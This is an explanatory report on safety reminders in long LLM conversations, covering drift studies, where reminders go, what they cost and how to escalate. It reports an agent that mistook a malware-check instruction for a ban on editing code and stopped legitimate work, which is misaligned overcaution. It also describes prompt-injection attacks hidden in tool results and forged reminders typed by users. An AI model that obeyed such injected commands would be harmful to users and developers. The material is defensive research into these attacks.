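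A model that has broken a rule once does not always keep breaking it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the odds of following an instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven. After the first omission, agents still complied 55% of the time. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), models that had given a non-compliant answer often corrected themselves when asked to double-check, but GLM tended to abandon compliant answers and keep violations. There is therefore a real risk that one violation leads to more, but its size depends on the model and on what happens after the first violation.

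### Repeating a persona

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, is the most careful comparison of reminder schedules. Leins and colleagues had four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 on a clinical questionnaire. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the student stopped showing the symptoms described in the prompt.

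The researchers tried three messages: a repeat of the full persona, a two-sentence instruction to remember it, and a correction that a separate model wrote after comparing recent behaviour with the first ratings. They sent the first two either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or when the score moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. They sent the correction only when they detected drift.

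| Message | Timing | Messages per conversation | Final score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When drift appeared | 4 (median) | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When drift appeared | 5 (median) | 10.6 | 27% |
| Correction of the observed fault | When drift appeared | 3 (median) | 18.9 | 87% |

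Sending a reminder only when behaviour drifted past a threshold did not work detectably better than a fixed schedule. It also did not reduce the number of reminders, since the threshold was low enough that most conversations crossed it repeatedly. A higher threshold might do better, but behaviour would then drift further before a reminder was sent.

The correction worked best by a wide margin, though part of its advantage may come from how Leins and colleagues measured it. The model that wrote the correction saw the scores on each questionnaire item, and the same items determined the final result. The correction also had recent context that the other messages lacked. The result suggests that a developer should use a monitor to choose a reminder's content as well as its timing, but it does not show how much of the 87% came from naming the fault.

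### Three reminders or five

Leins and colleagues also tested a schedule of five reminders, one after every fourth turn from turn 8 to turn 24, in 200 conversations for each of the two fixed messages. With the short reminder, the average score fell by a total of 14.4 points when it was given five times and 16.0 when it was given three times. With the full persona, the falls were 12.8 and 13.1 points. These differences are small, and the researchers ran the two schedules separately and did not formally test the overall change.

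The gap was much larger in the ratings of turns 21 to 24, at 3.4 points for the short reminder and 4.6 for the full persona. But only the five-reminder group had received a message just before those turns, so the comparison mixes the number of reminders with how recent the last one was. By the final rating, when both groups had just received a reminder, the gap had shrunk to 1.3 and 0.3 points, respectively. The extra reminders seem to have helped mainly for a short time after each one.

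That is unsurprising, because the software deleted each reminder after a single reply. The context never held two copies at once, so the experiment could not show whether repeated copies crowd the context or whether a model learns to give them less weight. It does show that a reminder deleted this quickly has little lasting effect, at least on this persona.

### One exchange that lasted

A message that stays in the conversation can work for much longer. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real working sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original session. Five questions about coding invited the model to talk about itself, for example by naming its favourite programming language.

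A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual impersonal manner. A model that disclaimed preferences scored high, and one that declared a love of Python scored low. Of the 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after it than after meaningless text of the same length. This drift usually appeared early and did not keep growing.

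To reverse it, Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrated a one-line answer to a programming request. The exchange brought nearly all the models close to the top score. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect did not decline after 20 further exchanges, and on Claude Sonnet 5 it was still strong about 100 messages later. Repeating the exchange every 30 messages made no visible difference.

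However, the first exchange had already raised scores almost to 3, so repetition could add little. The text also nearly stated the answers, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences should be able to answer a question about its favourite language. The result shows that one instruction can have a lasting effect, but not whether repetition would help with a harder rule.

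Restating the session's original goal worked less well. Even when Ding and colleagues repeated it every 30 messages, its effect faded towards that of sending no message. This is weak evidence that goal reminders wear out, because the goal did not cover how an assistant should talk about itself, so repeating it was unlikely to solve that problem.

### The placebo result

Any short, orderly exchange might pull a model out of the style of a long session. Ding and colleagues tested this on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 by replacing the reminder with placebo exchanges, which had the same format but covered unrelated topics such as converting units.

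| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and demonstration | 2.91 |
| Reminder's instructions at the start and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points, so part of the benefit did not depend on the reminder's content. The reminder scored 0.91 points above the unit-conversion placebo (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.02) and 0.75 above the best placebo, so its content also mattered. The version with two copies of the instructions scored slightly higher than the reminder, but its second copy always came immediately before the question.

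The result was different for output format. Ding and colleagues asked for strictly formatted answers, such as a table with exact columns, and checked them with software. The pass rate was 82.1% without any inserted text, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo, so the reminder's content added nothing detectable. The benefit also faded, with the pass rate falling from 95.0% just after the reminder to 85.4% about 100 messages later. A reminder can therefore wear off at different rates for different behaviours, and a safety rule may not last as long as a tone of voice.

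### Reminders of a goal

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether repeating a goal keeps models on task. Three older open-weight models played customers with fixed aims, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a direct flight. At each turn $t$, the researchers compared the test model's probabilities for the next token, $q_t$, with those of GPT-4.1, $p_t$, using

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

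The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, a model judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer and the goal rose by 16% to 27%. In some cases, drift resumed in later turns.

Another table in the paper gives quite different divergences and ratings for some of the same models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The measured benefit also depends on GPT-4.1 being a good standard, since a test model could differ from GPT-4.1 and still pursue the goal.

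Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. To estimate this level, they fitted the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

plus random noise. The change is zero when $D_t = -a/b$. With reminders, this estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

The fits are weaker evidence for this theory than they look. Most of the estimated slopes were close to $-1$, which is what random variation around a constant average would produce, because a turn with unusually high drift tends to be followed by an ordinary one. The slope for the 8B model with reminders was $-2.44$, and a slope below $-2$ implies swings that grow each turn instead of settling. It is still plausible that drift levels off, but a developer cannot use these estimates to work out how long a reminder's effect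 lasts. The study also tested only one reminder schedule in these customer conversations.

### From persona to harm

The persona and goal studies show that repeated messages can change a model's behaviour in long conversations. But a model can give dangerous advice while staying in character, and naming a favourite programming language is harmless, so the studies do not show how many harmful responses a given reminder schedule would prevent.

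Kim and colleagues ran the closest test that measured harm. They let SafeRemind insert its safety question up to four times in a model's thinking before one answer, instead of once. The share of harmful requests that the model answered safely rose from 90% to 97%, while its refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions rose from 19.2% to 24.4%. More reminders therefore made the model more cautious, not less responsive to them. But the reminders all came before a single answer, so the model had no history of irrelevant reminders to learn from.

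### A test that would settle it

A dose-response test would vary the number of earlier reminders while keeping everything else the same. Each conversation could last 40 turns and end with the same risky request and the same reminder. The earlier turns would contain 0, 1, 4 or 16 reminders. Because every conversation would end with a fresh reminder, the number of reminders would not be confounded with how recent the last one was, as it was in the comparison of three reminders with five.

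The content of the added messages would separate the possible causes.

| Added earlier in the conversation | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | Crowding |
| Reminders on harmless turns, where the model rightly carries on | Discounting |
| Reminders that applied and that the model followed | Whether useful repetition helps or hurts |
| Reminders that applied and that the model ignored | Precedent |

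Researchers would have to write the earlier replies themselves so that the conversations differ only in the intended way. The precedent condition also needs a version with the same harmful replies but no reminders, because one harmful reply may encourage another even without a reminder.

Let $h_R(n)$ be the share of harmful final responses after $n$ earlier reminders, and $h_N(n)$ the share after $n$ pieces of neutral text. If

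$$h_R(n) - h_N(n)$$

grows above zero as $n$ increases, the reminders are weakening the last one for some reason other than their length. If it is negative, the earlier copies are still helping. A rise in $h_N(n)$ itself would point to crowding. The researchers should run the test both with the copies left in the conversation and with each copy deleted after one reply.

A second experiment would measure how long a reminder's effect lasts. It would give the reminder once, without repeating it at the end, and place the risky request 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 turns later. The copying method of Ding and colleagues would suit this well because researchers could test each distance without disturbing the main conversation.

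Tests of how often to repeat a reminder must use requests for which the rate of safe responses can either rise or fall. Salmani and Lewis's set-up, in which safe responses fell to about 45% by the eleventh reply, would meet this requirement better than one in which models almost always refuse. But a convincing test would need dozens of harmful requests instead of their two, because running one request repeatedly shows little about how models respond to others.

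Such a test also needs many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful responses from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$\frac{7.85 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

conversations. Ending the same conversation in different ways should reduce the number, since each conversation then serves as its own comparison.

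The researchers should pair every harmful ending with a harmless counterpart and report each model separately. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a safety reminder lowered the average violation rate across 17 models from 90.1% to 84.6% and changed over-refusal only modestly for most models. But one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless requests to refusing 96.3%. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this increase, and reporting only an average across models would have hidden it.

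### A provisional rule

Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to send a reminder when the model is about to do something risky, and to use a schedule only as a backup. In a long chat, the first scheduled copy could come by the fifth user turn, since Salmani and Lewis saw most of the decline in safety by the sixth reply. After that, one copy every ten turns or so seems a reasonable starting point, though this interval is a judgement, not a measured optimum. It assumes that each copy stays in the conversation. If the software deletes the copy after one reply, the developer should send it again whenever the rule matters. In either case, the developer should also resend it if a summary of the conversation removes it.

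The software should suppress a repeat when the last copy is still in the conversation, the model has been following it and there is no new risk. If the travel customer mentions that Dana Price recommended a restaurant, a monitor might flag the name, but a second privacy reminder would add nothing. If the customer then asks for Dana's room number, the software should send the reminder again, even if the last one was recent. A new person, a new tool or a more serious action should always lift the suppression.

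If a reminder did not apply, the developer should fix its trigger, because sending more copies would only add irrelevant examples. If the reminder did apply but the model ignored it, repeating the same sentence probably won't work well, since specific corrections worked much better for Leins and colleagues. The next message should identify the error, for example "This booking belongs to another customer, so do not give out the hotel."

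*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a programming agent whose software limits how often it sends some reminders. If the agent still does not respond, the software lets it continue. That is sensible for an unfinished to-do list, where the agent may be right to ignore the reminder and endless repetition would trap it in a loop. For a serious safety rule, the software should also stop repeating the reminder, but it should then block the action or pass the case to a person.

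## Writing the reminder and placing it in the conversation

A reminder that identifies the specific problem tends to work better than a general warning, but quoting a dangerous instruction can lead a weaker model to follow that instruction. The reminder's position in the conversation affects how much authority it has and whether a user can forge it. A reminder that expires early may be gone before the rule becomes relevant.

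### General warnings, rules and specific notes

A developer can give a general warning, restate a rule, or describe what the monitor has found. For the travel assistant, the general warning might be "Please be careful with personal information." The restated rule might be "Share booking details only with the person who booked", and the description of what the monitor has found might be "The booking in the search result above belongs to another customer."

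The general warning fits almost any situation, but the model has to work out what is wrong. With the rule, the model still has to notice that it applies. The specific note supplies the fact that the model is most likely to miss, but it does more damage when it is a false alarm. If the software wrongly tells the model that a customer's own booking belongs to someone else, the model will probably withhold it.

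No published experiment seems to compare all three on the same harmful requests. In the persona study by Leins and colleagues, correcting the observed fault reduced the rate of drift by 87%, far more than restating the persona did, but the study did not measure harm. Wang and colleagues ran a more relevant test that varied only what DART's reminder quoted. One version warned of danger without pointing to any part of the conversation, while another quoted the passage that had moved the model's internal state furthest towards danger. They tested each model with both versions on the same 40 harmful and 40 harmless conversations, with the reminder arriving at the same moment.

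| Model | Attack success, no quotation | Attack success, passage quoted | Harmless conversations without a refusal, no quotation | Harmless conversations without a refusal, passage quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 40% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 52.5% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42.5% | 32.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 50% | 85% | 87.5% |

Quoting the passage helped the three larger models and hurt the smallest. Each difference in attack success is only four or five conversations, so the result for Qwen3-8B could easily be chance on its own. But the same model did much worse in another test, where an attacker's command hidden in a tool result told the agent to steal data. With the quoting reminder, attack success against Qwen3-8B rose from 33% to 87% (from 5 to 13 of 15 cases), which is unlikely to be chance. It also rose from 7% to 38% for Llama-3.1-8B,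 but fell to zero for Qwen3-14B and from 60% to 13% for Qwen3-32B.

Wang and colleagues think that weaker models take the quoted command as the newest instruction and obey it, whereas stronger ones treat it as an example of what to avoid. This is plausible, but the data-theft test had no version without a quotation, so it can't show that the quotation was the cause. Model size doesn't reliably predict whether the reminder will work either, because on MT-AgentRisk the quoting reminder stopped every attack on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer should therefore test the reminder against known attacks on the particular model to check that fewer succeed.

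### How a quotation can backfire

*Feedback That Backfires* offers a possible mechanism. It tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, just after a tool call failed. As in most agent software, the failed call stayed in the conversation, followed by an error message. The probability of the failed call, among four possible next calls, rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards.

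The study separated the effect of the call's text from the effect of learning that it had failed. Let $a$ be the failed call and $C$ the conversation before it. $C_n$ adds the call and a neutral acknowledgement that it was received, while $C_f$ adds the call and the error message. Then

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid C_f)}{p(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{p(a \mid C_n)}{p(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{p(a \mid C_f)}{p(a \mid C_n)}.$$

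The first term on the right is the effect of having the call's text in the context, and it accounted for 83% of the increase. The second, the effect of being told that the call failed, was small, and for tool calls it made a repeat slightly more likely. In a separate test on repairing programs, the error message pushed the models away from the failed code, but their tendency to copy that code was many times stronger.

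Other comparisons also suggest that the text of the failed call leads the model to repeat it. An error message that included the call roughly doubled the chance that the model would write it again, while a more detailed explanation of the mistake made no detectable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the increase. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came mostly from removing the call's text.

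Deleting failed attempts without leaving a note led a small model to repeat its mistakes more often. When the model, which had half a billion parameters, ran freely on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. This rose to 80% when the software deleted each failure, because the model always chose the most likely next token and deletion returned it to the context that had produced the mistake. When the software left a short description of each failure instead, the figure was 16%, but the study was too small to be sure of that improvement, and the model did not complete more tasks.

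These results concern failed calls in tiny models, and larger models in the same family copied less. They make the explanation for Qwen3-8B more believable but don't show that current large models have the same weakness. Still, it is easy to avoid the quotation by having the reminder refer to "the search result above". The reminder should also leave out the information it protects, since "Do not reveal that Dana Price is in room 412" repeats the room number to the model.

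### Facts, orders and conditions

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* advises developers to tell the model what has changed and let it act on that. Claude models learn in training to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come from the developer, so Anthropic expects an instruction such as "ignore what the user said" to work less well than a statement of the new fact. Anthropic trains these models, so its advice is informed, but the guide gives no measurements and the advice may not apply to other companies' models.

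A reminder that only states a fact is sometimes too weak. "This booking belongs to another customer" doesn't specify whether the model may share the booking, and a model that no longer reliably applies the privacy rule could get this wrong. One of Anthropic's own examples is an instruction to include type annotations in every later coding suggestion. One sensible approach is to state a fact about the situation and then the rule that applies to it.

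The reminder also needs to make clear when the rule doesn't apply. In *Regression*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a developer reports that Anthropic's hosted agent service added an instruction to check for malware each time an agent read a file. The agent spent time and tokens on the check, concluded that the code was harmless, then took the instruction as a ban on changing any code and stopped. This is one user's account, but the failure is easy to understand if the agent couldn't tell that the ban applied only when the check found malware.

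Anthropic puts the "when relevant" clause for its long-conversation reminder in the opening system prompt, so it doesn't have to be repeated in each copy of the reminder. But "relevant" is vague, and a persistent user could try to persuade the model that a privacy rule is irrelevant to a request from a colleague. A condition the model can check, such as "If the request doesn't need another person's booking details, carry on as normal," is harder to dispute. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such a clause on its own.

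### Where the reminder goes

Rules that always apply belong in the opening system prompt. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the guide to a software component that adds reminders to agents, recommends keeping them there because the software sends them with every request. In a long conversation, however, these rules end up far from the latest message, which is the problem reminders are meant to solve.

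The end of the user's message is much closer to the request, and Anthropic's consumer apps put the long-conversation reminder there. But text there has only the user's authority. Anthropic's models give the developer's system instructions priority over the user's when the two conflict, but a reminder in the user's message doesn't get that priority when a customer insists on an exception.

A user can also type a fake reminder in the same position. Anthropic's warning about such fakes could make its models doubt genuine reminders too. Its rule that genuine reminders never loosen restrictions reduces this problem. The model can follow a reminder that adds a restriction with little risk, because a forged one mostly inconveniences the person who typed it.

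A separate system message avoids both problems on models that support it. Anthropic launched these messages with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The developer's software adds a message with the system role after the user's message. The model treats it as an instruction from the developer, and it takes priority over the opening system prompt from then on. Users can't give their own text the same rank by imitating the reminder's tags, because the software still sends that text with the user role.

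This authority is dangerous if the software copies outside text into the message. Anthropic tells developers not to put web pages, retrieved documents or raw tool results there, because the model would follow any instructions they contained. This is another reason not to quote in the reminder, since a quotation like DART's in a system message would give an attacker's command the developer's authority.

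The same problem arises when a second model writes the reminder, since its text could repeat something from a malicious page. Pydantic's component sends such text with the user role and adds a fixed note that a model wrote it and that it ranks below the developer's instructions and the user's request. For models that can't take system messages partway through a conversation, the component puts ordinary reminders inside a system tag. A user could presumably imitate this tag unless the software removes such tags from what users type.

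### Reminders after a tool result

A reminder is often most useful just after a tool returns something sensitive, but some models are less likely to follow it there. Attackers can hide instructions in web pages and files for an agent to read and obey. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist such attacks. It warns that, as a side effect, these models may treat a system message directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it.

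Anthropic's solution for new user input is to put it in the same message as the tool result, after the result. It still recommends putting reminders in a separate system message after that one. If the user hasn't written anything new, the reminder directly follows the tool result, where these two models may ignore it. A developer who uses these models should test that case.

The travel company could instead send the reminder right after the customer asks about Dana Price, before the assistant searches for the booking. The model would then see the rule before the room number, and no tool result would come just before the reminder and make it look suspicious. This works only if the reminder is still visible when the search result arrives.

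### How long each copy stays

A mid-conversation system message normally stays in the conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic added a temporary version in beta, under a label dated 21 August, according to its release notes. If the developer marks a message as turn-scoped, the model sees it only until the next user message. The developer's software keeps sending the expired message, but the API hides it from the model and doesn't charge for it.

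Deleting the old copy instead would change the earlier part of the conversation, so the provider couldn't reuse the work it has already done on everything after that point. On Anthropic's newest models, deletion also invalidates the saved reasoning from later steps. For the same reason, the software must resend an expired message exactly as it was, even if it contains a count or time that is now wrong.

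A tool result also makes a turn-scoped reminder expire, because the API delivers tool results in messages with the user role. If the travel company sends such a reminder when the customer asks about Dana Price, it disappears as soon as the search returns the hotel and room number. The software can send another copy after the tool result, as Anthropic suggests for agents that use tools repeatedly. With Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, a lasting reminder before the search looks safer, because these models may ignore the later copy.

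Pydantic offers both lifetimes and a reasonable rule for choosing between them. It recommends temporary reminders for the next step or for values that change, such as the remaining budget, and lasting ones for instructions the agent will need several steps later. An optional setting skips a lasting reminder while an identical copy is still in the history the model can see, and adds it again after a summary has removed it.

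### What repetition costs

A model normally takes in the whole conversation again for each reply, so a lasting reminder adds to the cost of every later turn. Suppose the software adds a reminder of $m$ tokens on each of $n$ turns, with one request per turn. If every copy stays, the model processes one copy on the first turn, two on the second and so on, for a total of

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

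For a 200-token reminder and 50 turns, this is $200 \times 1{,}275 = 255{,}000$ tokens, counting a token each time the model processes it. If each copy expires after its turn, the total is $200 \times 50 = 10{,}000$. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic, so the reminders would cost $2.04 per conversation if they accumulate and $0.08 if they expire. If an agent makes several tool calls per turn, $n$ should count requests instead of turns, since the calls add requests.

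Prompt caching narrows this gap. The provider stores its work on the beginning of a request, and charges less when a later request starts with exactly the same text. In September, Anthropic charged 2.5% of the normal input price for reading cached text on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and 10% on its other models. If reading costs a fraction $r$ of the normal price, lasting copies on every turn cost as much as

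$$mn + r\,\frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

new tokens, ignoring any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

| Schedule over 50 turns | Tokens without caching | Equivalent new tokens, $r = 0.1$ | Equivalent new tokens, $r = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy every turn, all stay | 255,000 | 34,500 | 16,125 |
| A copy every turn, each expires | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Copies at turns 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45, all stay | 26,000 | 3,500 | 1,625 |
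| One copy on the first turn, which stays | 10,000 | 1,180 | 445 |

With caching, a few lasting copies of the reminder are cheaper than a new temporary copy on every turn. Keeping all 50 copies is also fairly cheap, but it leaves 10,000 tokens of repeated text in the context by the end, which may distract the model. When a temporary copy expires, the provider has to process the model's last reply again. This probably adds little to the cost, because the provider would have had to process the new reply as input anyway.

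Caching also makes it expensive to add a reminder to the opening system prompt partway through a conversation. The prompt comes before all the messages, so changing it prevents the provider from reusing its earlier processing of them. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, at $r = 0.1$, the next request would cost as much as 100,000 new tokens instead of about 10,000. Adding a system message at the end avoids this cost because it leaves the earlier text unchanged.

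### Rewriting a poor reminder

Suppose the travel company's software adds this text to the end of the customer's message, then deletes it after one reply:

> SYSTEM WARNING: The user is trying to steal data. They wrote "Which hotel is Dana Price staying at?" Never discuss bookings. Ignore the user and refuse.

A better version would be a separate system message, which stays in the conversation:

> The question above names someone who is not on this customer's booking. Share booking details only with the person who booked. You can offer to pass on a message. If a request doesn't need another person's booking details, carry on as normal.

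| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| State that the name is not on the booking instead of accusing the customer of theft | The software can check the name against its records, but it can't know the customer's intention. |
| Remove the quotation | A weaker model may act on quoted text, and the customer's words should not gain the developer's authority. |
| Replace "Never discuss bookings" with the exact rule | The customer still needs help with their own flights and hotel. |
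| Replace "Ignore the user and refuse" with an offer to pass on a message | Claude models resist orders to work against the user. Kidney alerts also seemed to do better when they recommended an action, though this may not carry over to models. |
| Add a condition for carrying on | The reminder will still be visible when the customer asks about the weather. |
| Use a separate system message without a warning label | It outranks the customer's text, and the customer can't forge it by typing a similar label. |
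| Place it before the search and let it stay | The model needs the rule when the search result arrives, and a temporary copy would have expired. |

The new version is longer, at about 40 words, but the software needs to resend it only if a summary removes it or the risk changes. Most of the reasons come from separate tests or from developers' guides, so the company should still compare the two versions on the model it uses.

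## Choosing how strong the intervention is and who receives it

Besides adding a reminder, a developer can have the software respond to a trigger by recording the event, giving the model background facts, notifying a person or asking for approval, passing the request to a weaker model, or stopping. Stronger responses can prevent more harm, but their false alarms do more damage. Responses that depend on people also reintroduce alert fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved most of the dangerous commands in a test and did worse after answering many earlier prompts.

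### A ladder of responses

The medical evidence for tiering warnings by severity is observational, so the thresholds below are judgements. The order of the interventions is also rough, because switching models can disturb a user less than asking for approval.

| Response | In the travel assistant | When to use it | Harm of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Log a question about another person | The evidence is weak, or the trigger is new | Less privacy, and time spent on reviews |
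| Give the model background facts | "This booking belongs to another customer" | The model might miss a fact that matters | The model acts on a wrong or irrelevant fact |
| Remind the model | Restate the rule on booking details | The risk is plausible and the model can handle it | A worse answer or a needless refusal |
| Show the user a notice | Explain that bookings are private | The user can reduce the risk | Annoyance, and less attention to later notices |
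| Ask a person to approve | Confirm the cancellation of a flight | The action is serious and the person can judge it | Delay, and eventually automatic approval |
| Switch to another model | Use a model that can't search bookings | The danger comes from what the first model can do | A less capable answer |
| Stop | Block the release of a room number | The harm is severe or irreversible, and the evidence is strong | Legitimate work fails |

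Seriousness and certainty can partly substitute for each other. Let $p$ be the trigger's positive predictive value. If a response prevents harm $B$ when the risk is real and causes harm $C$ when it is not, it does more good than damage when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{B}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If 8.3% of a monitor's flags are correct, as in the earlier example, the right-hand side is about 11, so the response must prevent at least eleven times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. A mild reminder could meet that condition for many risks, but ending the conversation would meet it only for very serious ones. If 90% of flags were correct, a response could be justified even if a false alarm did several times as much harm as a correct one prevented.

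Nobody can measure $B$ and $C$ precisely, but rough values are enough to rule out some combinations. When several responses pass, the best one has the largest value of $pB - (1-p)C$, and it is not always the strongest.

### Recording without intervening

Recording lets a developer measure how often a trigger is correct before connecting it to a stronger intervention. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days. It wanted the data partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to find and reduce false alarms.

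Although this response is silent, it can still deter people from giving the model private data. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the retention policy. A company might reasonably withhold confidential documents for the same reason.

### Background facts: OpenAI's safety summaries

Some risks are visible only across several conversations. For example, a ChatGPT user might describe suicidal thoughts one evening and ask an ordinary question about medicines the next day. A model given only the second conversation has no information that would call for caution.

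In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them separate from the general memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers.

OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long the model should take it into account. The right lifetime is hard to choose because a suicidal crisis can pass in days or return after months.

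When signs of risk are uncertain, a summary of what happened is more suitable than an instruction to refuse, because the model can decide whether those events matter now. OpenAI reports safer responses in its own tests and no meaningful change in users' preferences in everyday chats.

The main danger is that an inaccurate safety summary can carry a false alarm from one conversation into the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could reflect many trivial slips or, much worse, a smaller number of serious errors. If a summary recorded a novelist's murder scene as evidence of violent intentions, the novelist might get guarded answers in later conversations without knowing why.

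### Reminders, and the users who resent them

A reminder can be mild if a stronger check comes after it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that scans web pages, files and other tool results for text meant to take control of the programming agent. When the monitor finds some, the software adds a warning before the agent reads the result, instructing it to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The agent still gets the content, which may be harmless. If the agent follows the hidden text anyway, a separate classifier can block the resulting action.

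Reminders about the user are harder to get right. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald collects complaints about Anthropic's long-conversation reminder. As Fitzgerald quotes it, the reminder told Claude not to open with praise, to examine the user's theories critically, and to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of someone who showed signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. Users could read this text in Claude's displayed reasoning. Fitzgerald describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a suspicious critic, and quotes a user whose long conversations all ended up being about the reminders.

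These are anecdotes. Fitzgerald doesn't count how many long conversations went wrong, and people who had no trouble had little reason to write about it. Anthropic may also have changed the wording since.

usize (2026) reports another anecdote in *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*. Harmless but oddly formatted text seemed to trigger an ethics reminder, and the software moved later tests to an older model. The evidence for the reminder was Claude's reasoning, and usize accepts that Claude may have invented the reminder.

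Safety is a good reason to use some reminder of this kind. Models drift in long conversations and tend to agree with the people they talk to, so someone who is losing touch with reality could receive hours of encouragement. Honest criticism is also useful to a healthy user with a bad theory.

It's impossible to tell from the complaints whether the reminders were false alarms. A person with a delusion would probably find honest criticism suspicious too, so a successful reminder could lead to the same complaint as a needless one. Someone would have to read the conversations to tell the two apart, as reviewers did with clinicians' overrides.

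Even so, the complaints suggest a plausible design fault. Conversation length is very weak evidence of mental illness, and most people who talk to a model for hours are presumably working. The mental-health instruction was conditional, which should have limited the harm, but it came with an instruction to be more critical of everyone. A better design would put the rule against flattery in the opening system prompt, where it applies from the start, and send the mental-health reminder only when a monitor finds signs of trouble.

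### Notices to users

ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, and some laws now require such notices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

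For adults, the bill requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It exempts bots that only provide customer service, so the travel assistant would not need either notice. New York's companion law, as it took effect in November 2025, also required a notice every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, but for users of every age.

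California has since gone further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It amends the code section containing the three-hour rule (GovBuddy, 2026), so operators should work from the amended section, not the 2025 bill. The new law also imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. An operator that chooses the second option will send many adults notices intended for minors.

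A three-hour interval is easy to enforce but does little about drift. Someone who sends a message every two minutes will have sent about 90 before the first notice, long after most of the decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis measured has occurred. The notice can at best reduce the time people spend with a chatbot or correct a mistaken belief about it. It doesn't change the chatbot's answers unless the operator also sends a reminder to the model.

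Alert fatigue should be a smaller problem here than in hospitals, because even a heavy user would see only a few of these notices a day. A more basic concern is that the notices may have no effect. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine, and the kidney-injury trial showed that giving people accurate information does not necessarily improve the outcome. The notice could even hurt a lonely user by interrupting the one conversation they find comforting, though this is speculation.

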